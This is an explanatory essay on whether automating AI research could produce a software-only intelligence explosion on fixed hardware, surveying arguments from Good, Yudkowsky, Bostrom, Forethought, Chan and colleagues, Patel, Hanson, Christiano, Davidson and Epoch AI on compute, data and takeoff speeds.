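# Can AI progress accelerate through software alone? The argument for an intelligence explosion without new hardware or physical experiments

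## What AI progress is made of, and what "software alone" means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in the 1960s. It now matters in practice because the leading AI companies openly aim to automate their own research.

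A software-driven intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less through better software alone, with a roughly fixed stock of computer chips. It is also called a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity. Whether it could happen depends on what goes into AI progress and how much of that AI systems could supply themselves.

### Compute, data and research labour

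The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models. These are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train them on huge quantities of text, then refine them for work such as conversation or programming. Building better models takes compute, data and research labour.

Compute means computing hardware and the calculations it performs. A developer gets more of it by spending more on chips or by buying newer chips that do more calculations per dollar. More compute can improve a model even when little else changes. The research organisation Forethought gives an early example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-3 was basically a larger version of GPT-2, which mostly babbled, but it could hold a coherent dialogue and write working code.

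In this debate, "software" has a much broader meaning than in everyday use and covers everything that improves AI other than more compute. It includes the structure of the neural network, the training method, the techniques for obtaining good data, and the "scaffolding" around a finished model, such as a program that lets it use a web browser or that links several models into one agent. OpenAI made a software advance when it turned its model GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by adapting it to informative dialogue and giving it a simple interface, though that advance is hard to quantify.

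Forethought groups the quantity of data with compute but counts better data as software. The gains from better data can be large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful pruning and selection of its training data. But the same report finds that AI-generated (synthetic) data still does not replace real data in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. So an improvement can count as software and still depend on material from outside the computer.

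Research labour is the thinking that goes into AI research, which people and AI systems now share. Full automation of AI research would mean that AI systems can do every task in the field as well as the people who do it now. Recursive self-improvement is a looser term for AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which then contribute more. It comes in degrees, and weak forms are common. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, without an intelligence explosion. In their account, AI could differ because, as AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the process that leads to the next one.

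### Where the compute goes

AI companies use their chips to run experiments that show which ideas work, to do the final training runs that produce finished models, and to run those models for users, which is called inference. "Research compute" here means the computing power used for experiments.

The final training run takes a small part of the development budget, though it attracts most of the public attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of that went to the final runs of the models it released. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account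 for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Running models for users costs less than one might expect. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI also used press reports to estimate that Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. The balance then moved further towards research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, with at most 27% going to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

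Anthropic treats its compute as a single resource that all these uses share. Automated researchers are programs that need chips too, so a company with a fixed stock of hardware can run more of them only by leaving fewer chips for their experiments.

### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much compute it saves. The savings can come in training a model to a given level of ability (training efficiency) or in running a model of that level (inference efficiency).

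Suppose a model takes 1,000 units of compute to train, and each copy uses 1 unit a day to run. If researchers double training efficiency, the company can train the same model with 500 units, or use all 1,000 to train a better model that would previously have needed 2,000. If they double inference efficiency instead, each copy uses half a unit a day, and the chips that used to run 1,000 copies can run 2,000. When the models are used for AI research, better training efficiency provides more capable researchers, and better inference efficiency provides more of them. There is no settled way to convert one gain into the other, which Chan and colleagues list among the weak points of existing models of the feedback loop.

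Past gains in efficiency have been fast, though estimates vary with what they include. Forethought cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. That figure omits improvements that developers make after the main training. For running models, Forethought cites a rougher estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months since late 2021, but this estimate is based on cost, so it also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought assumes a value between the two, about 6 months, for both training and running models. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months for training. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports a figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of roughly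 a fourfold gain a year within a single company, or a doubling every 6 months.

All of these numbers measure efficiency at tasks that models could already do. They provide little information about new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more than efficiency. Software progress is also hard to separate from growth in compute. The transformer, the network structure behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs, so some of the measured software progress may have depended on compute growing at the same time.

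### Fast software and slow hardware

A company can use improved software almost immediately. If its engineers find a way to run a model with half the compute, every copy can become more efficient as soon as they install the change. Some improvements take longer because they require a new training run, which can last months, but even these need no new construction.

Adding hardware takes months or years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying AI chips in bulk takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, building a very large data centre or a power plant takes two to three, and a major upgrade of a chip factory takes two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the largest sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Lovely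 (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that most American developers can put up the shell in 18 to 24 months, but the average wait for power is four years.

Although the hardware supply responds slowly, it is growing quickly because capacity that companies ordered years ago is arriving now. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which amounts to an increase of about a third every three months. It is therefore reasonable to treat hardware as "roughly fixed" during an explosion that lasts a few months, but not during one that takes several years. Forethought makes this assumption to isolate the effect of software, but expects that hardware would in reality keep growing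 and make an explosion more likely.

### Three kinds of feedback loop

Software is only one of the things AI could improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sorts the possibilities by how far the feedback reaches into the physical economy.

In a software explosion, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods, and the better AI that results improves them further, using the same chips. In a wider feedback loop, AI systems also design better chips, so each new generation of hardware does more calculations. Manufacturers then have to make those chips, which causes delays that software improvements avoid. In the widest loop, AI systems and robots also build the factories, equipment and power supply for chip production, which increases the number of chips as well as their quality.

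Someone who doubts the first kind can still expect one of the others. The dispute over software is largely about how quickly progress would accelerate and how much warning people would get. A loop that runs through factories takes longer to speed up and leaves visible signs, whereas a software loop could run inside one company's existing data centres.

### What progress might be independent of

People often ask whether AI progress could "decouple" from physical constraints, and the phrase can mean several things.

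"Software alone" can mean without growth in hardware. The claim is then that AI could keep improving at an accelerating rate while the number and quality of chips stayed about the same. The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a larger workforce with no extra chips may have to wait for them.

A different claim is that AI could advance without physical experiments or fresh data from the real world. AI research is mostly digital, so its experiments need compute but no laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that an AI system working on AI can quickly test a change and see the result, while advances in a field such as biology might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the world. Either claim could be true without the other. AI systems might become very good at AI research on existing chips and still have to wait for cell cultures in medical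 research. Or they might be able to learn nearly everything from simulation and existing records, but only with far more compute than anyone has.

The disagreement is over how much AI progress depends on hardware growth and on contact with the physical world. No serious participant in the debate claims that progress could be free of physical limits altogether, though "decoupling" could also mean that if taken literally. All software runs on machines that somebody has to build, power and cool, and a fixed stock of chips can only do so much, however good the programs. It is uncertain how far away that limit is.

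### What "accelerating" means

AI progress is already fast. To show what an acceleration would add, the table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

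Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, here 2, so its growth rate stays at 100% a year. In the super-exponential row, the factor rises from 2 to 3 to 4 and keeps rising, so the quantity grows by 500% in the fifth year.

Some super-exponential formulas reach infinity at a finite date, and mathematicians call such growth singular. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It reaches 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18, 8 after 21 and 16 after 22.5, and the formula has no finite value at month 24. No real quantity can grow to infinity, and Chan and colleagues say this limit applies to their own model, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The formula can still describe the early part of a process that later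 levels off.

A large one-time speed-up is different from continuing acceleration. If automation made software progress ten times faster and the pace then held steady, a quantity that had doubled once a year would double about every five weeks and grow a thousandfold in twelve months. That would be an upheaval, but the growth would still be exponential. Forethought therefore asks both how much full automation would raise the pace and whether the pace would then keep rising. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, as a necessary condition for a software-driven explosion. In the simplest models, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which measures the growth of the automated workforce relative to the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

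Some people expect a software-driven explosion because they believe automated researchers would multiply and improve faster than ideas became harder to find, so progress would accelerate sharply on existing chips. Others expect AI to speed up its own development only gradually, because experiments and training runs need compute and the supply of hardware cannot expand within weeks. A third group holds that much of what matters can only come from data, experiments and elapsed time in the physical world.

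## The case for a software-driven explosion

I. J. Good's original argument takes up only a few lines of his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
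4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

These steps alone do not imply an explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. They do not establish how long each improvement would take. The argument also requires that each improvement make the next one easy enough, a premise Good did not prove.

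Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as good at designing machines, and the first takes 12 months to do it. If each improvement is one and a half times as hard as the one before, the second machine takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and the steps keep getting shorter. If each improvement is three times as hard, the second machine takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though every machine is better than the last. Good's claims about what the machines could design are true in both cases.

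Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking a developer gets each time it uses a system's thinking to build better algorithms or faster computers. Yudkowsky looked for clues in the history of computer chips, chess programs and human evolution. Our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size over a few million years, apparently without exponentially more selection pressure for each further gain. This suggests that better minds did not become drastically harder to produce, at least over that range. The evidence is loose, because natural selection does not work the way an engineer does and those brains did not redesign themselves. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the question. He wanted each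 side to write down its assumed returns as a curve that could be checked against history.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. People supply most of the effort at first, but past a certain point the system does, and the effort then grows with the system's intelligence. The table shows what happens if the system supplies all the effort and that effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*.

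| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | Rate of change | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to *I* | constant | linear |
| stays the same | proportional to *I* | exponential |
| falls in proportion to 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | super-exponential, infinite at a finite date |

The formula helps organise the question, but researchers can't use it to calculate an answer because there is no agreed unit of intelligence and nobody has measured recalcitrance. To get further, they had to replace intelligence and recalcitrance with quantities they could estimate.

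### From chips to software

In a March 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson described a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software without needing new hardware. This was their answer to sceptics, who had often argued that an intelligence explosion would have to wait for factories to make better chips.

The argument starts from full automation of AI research. Soon afterward, a developer could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and software progress would jump to a faster pace. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the work gets harder over time. Progress would keep accelerating only if the automated workforce grew faster than the research became harder.

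To judge which force is stronger, Eth and Davidson compared how quickly AI software had improved with how quickly the research effort behind it had grown, using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. Software had probably improved faster. If that relationship held after full automation, each doubling of the automated workforce would more than double software quality, which would more than double the workforce again. Eth and Davidson thus put the premise that Good left unproved into a form that data can support or undermine.

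AI software has also progressed rapidly outside language models. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Algorithms in general have improved less evenly. A study of how well different families of algorithms handle very large datasets found that close to half had gained almost no efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency. The case for an explosion therefore assumes that AI software will keep improving like the fast group.

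The argument requires only ordinary improvements that feed back into the research, not a sudden leap in ability. Eth and Davidson also named two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They replied that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both obstacles could shrink as the explosion progressed. Davidson and Tom Houlden later simulated how far such an explosion might go.

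### Workers that a company can copy

AI research suits this kind of feedback because software can do it without a body. A digital researcher differs from a human one in four ways, most of which appear in Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds.

A developer pays once to train a model and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each new human researcher needs two decades or more of education.

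Digital researchers can also work faster. A program can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, and better chips or more efficient code can make the program run faster. This speedup is limited because a model produces its answer in sequence, and extra chips cannot shorten every step.

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn. One copy can write down the result of a failed experiment, and thousands of others can read the note at once. A developer can also use records of the copies' work to train the next version. This advantage is partial for now, because a model does not normally keep what it learns on the job as an employee does.

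Finally, when a better version of an AI system is ready, a company can switch every copy to it almost immediately, with no hiring or retraining. Chan and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for treating software as the more urgent case. The other is that AI systems are quickly getting better at AI research.

Robots lack most of these advantages. A company can copy a robot's software just as easily, but each extra robot needs motors, sensors and a battery, and someone has to build, ship and repair it. The physical properties of the objects it handles also limit how fast it can work. A construction firm with a perfect robot design would still need years to make enough robots for the world's building sites, while an AI company with a perfect digital researcher could run it on every suitable chip it had within days.

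Chan and colleagues give further reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. It has many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's and have unmatched data on it.

### Twenty million researchers

How large could the digital workforce be? Chan and colleagues estimate it from the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write, that one company could produce. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. For a day of research they use about 5 × 10⁵ tokens, the average output of models that worked for up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. The division is simple:

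10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate is 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers leading AI companies employ now. It ranges from 2 million to 200 million, because a day's research might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It could cost much more if, for example, it needed a larger model or had to think longer about each problem. Even at 100 times the cost, there would still be 200,000 researchers, and the cost would have to rise 10,000-fold to reduce the number to 2,000.

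Other assumptions also inflate the estimate. The calculation uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models and leaves nothing for customers. It also counts what a model writes in a day rather than what it achieves. Forethought noted in 2025 that AI systems could beat human experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but that people did better when they had longer. The estimate is best read as the number of expert-level systems that existing chips could run if such systems existed, and it provides no evidence that they do.

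Having 10,000 times as many researchers would not make progress 10,000 times faster. Many of them would have the same ideas, especially if they were copies of one model. Some problems can't be solved until others are. The researchers would also need chips for their experiments. If 20 million of them shared the research compute that 2,000 people use now, each would have a ten-thousandth of what a human researcher has today. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

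How much a larger workforce speeds up progress depends heavily on how well the work can be divided. If the rate of progress rose with the square root of the number of researchers, 10,000 times as many researchers would make progress 100 times faster. If it rose with the fourth root, progress would be only 10 times faster. These exponents are illustrative, but either speed-up would be enormous.

Chan and colleagues argue that adding researchers should speed up AI progress, because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked at a tenth of the speed. This thought experiment shows that research labour matters, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a large increase. A company that gained millions of researchers would run short of chips, whereas one that lost most of its researchers would have chips standing idle.

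### The feedback loop and its frictions

An explosion requires a large workforce that keeps growing as a result of its own work. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and this workforce then produces better AI systems, which expand it again.

One estimate of how fast an automated research workforce could grow is based on the falling price of running a language model of a given ability. That price has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the whole drop came from software and went into running more researchers, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold in about two years at the slowest rate and about eight months at the fastest. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the price drop comes from cheaper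 hardware, so growth on fixed chips would be somewhat slower.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the paper's co-authors. Eth and Davidson are too, so the paper develops the Forethought argument more than it independently tests it. It does, however, openly acknowledge four kinds of friction.

Of the frictions they consider, Chan and colleagues are most confident that diminishing returns can be overcome. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. Chan and colleagues think an automated workforce could grow fast enough to compensate, since the main estimates of r they cite are above 1. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified.

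They are much less sure about compute and data. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model, though developers already make some predictions from very small experiments. According to a projection the authors cite, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models have got around such limits in mathematics and programming by learning from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research offers similarly quick feedback.

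Tasks that resist automation could also limit the speedup. If AI systems did 95% of the work instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, the whole process would be 20 times faster, and it could get no faster until AI took over some of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues reply that explosive growth is still possible if automation spreads quickly enough, and they cite a theoretical model by Davidson and others. That model includes automated research on hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports the case for an explosion without new hardware. Chan and colleagues have no measurements of which tasks will be hardest to automate.

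The last friction is training time. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten it. Developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and better training methods could shorten the run. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

They conclude only that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. They judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

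### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on the Dwarkesh Podcast, came to a bolder conclusion in November 2026. He had been a prominent doubter of short timelines. In a June 2025 post on the podcast's website, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that AI systems' inability to keep learning on the job was a huge bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, most of a decade away or more.

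In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks they would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

Part of Patel's evidence comes from inside the companies, including a finding by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Other forecasters changed their estimates because of the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, records that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Since many of these changes are based on one report, they should not count as separate evidence. Some of what Patel has heard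 is also impossible to check. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes his story of an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months but would not explain why.

Patel's more distinctive reason is AI's recent progress in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI systems have shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics, but he finds their progress more striking because they made it without that ability.

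Patel thinks the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept may be worth more to them than a hundred solved problems. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use these without knowing why they work. Persistence and wide knowledge may then be enough for many advances. Patel's example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already recognised the value of its central mechanism. A system that patiently combined known ideas might find such things sooner. However, it is easy to see which ideas belonged together once somebody has combined them, which weakens the example.

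Patel also has to explain how skill at AI research would lead to skill at everything else. He concedes that present systems are worse than people at almost every job, writing that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, because improvements in learning methods tend to carry over from one task to another. Engineers designed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for writing and images. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests that automated researchers could make as much progress in one year as the field made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting system would have broad abilities, even if the automated researchers that built it were good at little except AI research.

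Critics replied that this skips the difficult part. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers, argued that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measurements that a system can pursue without cheating, and that someone has to create the data and training environments this requires. Patel suggests measurements that would be hard to fake, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He does not show that progress on such tests would carry over to ordinary jobs, where success is often harder to define.

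He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and network structures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better structures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic examples. That work requires expertise in AI but not in other fields, so automated AI researchers could take it over, and the finding supports Wu less than it might seem to. However, the study covered only public datasets for pre-training, and companies may depend more on outside experts for the private data they use in later stages of training.

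## The case that acceleration will be gradual and tied to computing power

Most people who expect gradual acceleration agree that AI will speed up AI research, but they doubt that software can improve much faster than everything else. The chips that automated researchers need come from a supply chain that draws on much of the world economy. AI that falls short of the best human researchers will also be useful, so it will already be changing that economy before better AI arrives. On this view, progress speeds up over years, in many places at once, and roughly as fast as growth in compute allows.

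### One system or many

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can undercut almost every industry. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this would work, then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding a few years later, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of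 small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. People had invented writing, science and computers, but their brains had stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to what it could do.

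Hanson answered that being able to change yourself is different from knowing which changes would help. Yudkowsky saw the many flaws in human thinking as a sign that much better minds were within reach. Hanson objected that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

Hanson also argued in *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list discussion, that a single AI could outpace everyone else only if it had an enormous advantage in sharing ideas within itself. He reasoned that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with each other, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people, because the economy is so much larger than any one mind.

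This argument works well against a lone program in a laboratory, but less well against the workforce that Chan and colleagues describe. A company running millions of automated researchers would have a large research community inside its own data centres, so the comparison would no longer be between one mind and an economy, even if many of the researchers had the same ideas.

Hanson later listed fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team's AI could overtake the world. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes them in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. One was that progress in algorithms seems to result from progress in hardware. Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter that Hanson's citations were weaker than his assertions, but researchers at Epoch AI later made a similar argument about hardware with newer data.

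### Weaker AI comes first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate with his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, though writers differ on where it starts and ends.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and would have almost as much effect. Companies would therefore be using AI that could do a great deal before anyone built an AI that could do everything, and the economy would already be growing much faster. Self-improvement would not change this, because the weaker AI would also help to improve AI, only more slowly.

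Comparing humans with chimpanzees seems to count against Christiano's view. Human brains are about three times as large, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. If AI just below the human level were as economically useless as a chimpanzee, the world might change little until AI crossed some threshold. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers would design every generation of AI to be useful. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were a large exception to the usual pattern of gradual improvement.

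By his test, which AI Impacts also uses, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled over two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, which is closer to normal, it takes about 23 years.

A takeoff that passes this test could still feel sudden. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. The table gives the numbers, with human output fixed at 1.

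| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output very nearly doubles over the first four years, then doubles in the fifth. A little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though annual growth rises from 7% to 100% in three years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. The economy would not have had a four-year doubling by then, so the takeoff would be fast.

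Christiano was not certain of the outcome. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Before his work on software-driven explosions, Tom Davidson built a model in which software, hardware and spending all grow together. His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines takeoff by AI's capabilities rather than by economic output, because bottlenecks might delay the economic effects. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year if they made it a priority.

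Davidson first estimated how far AI would have to improve between those two points. He measured this in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. He based these estimates on loose evidence. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, a gap of roughly 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap closer to 100-fold.

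He then estimated how quickly developers would cross the gap, using this formula:

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expected investment to surge once AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would then roughly triple each year until it reached a limit. Total spending on chips would double about every three years. Calculations per dollar would also double about every three years at first, and software quality every 2.2 years. Together these trends would multiply effective compute by a little over three each year on average, enough to close a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years.

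That calculation leaves out the work AI would do during takeoff. Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the amount of research if AI keeps up on its share. If abundant AI labour does far more than keep up, Davidson estimated that the total could rise as much as eightfold, limited by the remaining human tasks. For an automated share *x*, his estimates of the speedup range from 1/(1 − *x*) to 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore makes research 1.25 to 2 times as fast, and automating 75% makes it 4 to 64 times as fast.

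In the full model, these effects feed back on each other. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks. This automation speeds up research on software and hardware, and it also makes the economy grow faster, which pays for larger training runs. The table shows how the estimated length of takeoff changed as Davidson added detail.

| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without AI automation | 8 years |
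| Full model without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary across their plausible ranges | 3 years |

The last estimate is shorter partly because it allows that AI research may be easier to automate than other work. It is also very uncertain, with takeoff lasting less than 10 months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth.

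Davidson assumed an initial software doubling time of two and a half years, which he called conservative. More recent estimates for training language models are between 4.5 and 8 months, and faster software progress would shorten the takeoff. But the model also leaves out data and delays in training and deploying new systems, both of which could lengthen it.

Davidson's 2023 model mainly covers the period before full automation, when growth in compute drives much of the progress. His later, narrower report with Eth, published at Forethought in 2025, covers what happens afterwards on roughly fixed hardware. The two are compatible, since a takeoff lasting several years could end in a short software-driven explosion. Davidson already thought in 2023 that AI would probably go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, because full automation would increase the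 effort spent on software research more than tenfold. His rough fit to past data also gave about 1.25 doublings of software quality for each doubling of cumulative research spending, which corresponds to a value of r above 1. But he allowed that a shortage of compute for experiments might hold software back.

Gradual progress can also be very fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put about a 15% chance on a takeoff of less than a year even if AI improved without sudden jumps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is terrifying.

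### Software and compute have grown together

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI progress depends on compute. They accepted that a software-driven explosion might be about as likely as not if software progress needed only research effort. But they thought it also needed data from experiments.

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that the compute used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown about three- to fourfold a year. Both grew faster in AI than in the other areas of software they had studied. If research effort and experiments each need the other, a huge automated workforce would make quick progress until it ran short of compute, and would then have to wait for more chips to be manufactured. Erdil and Barnett calculated that an explosion would fizzle out before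 software became ten times as efficient if research effort and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing.

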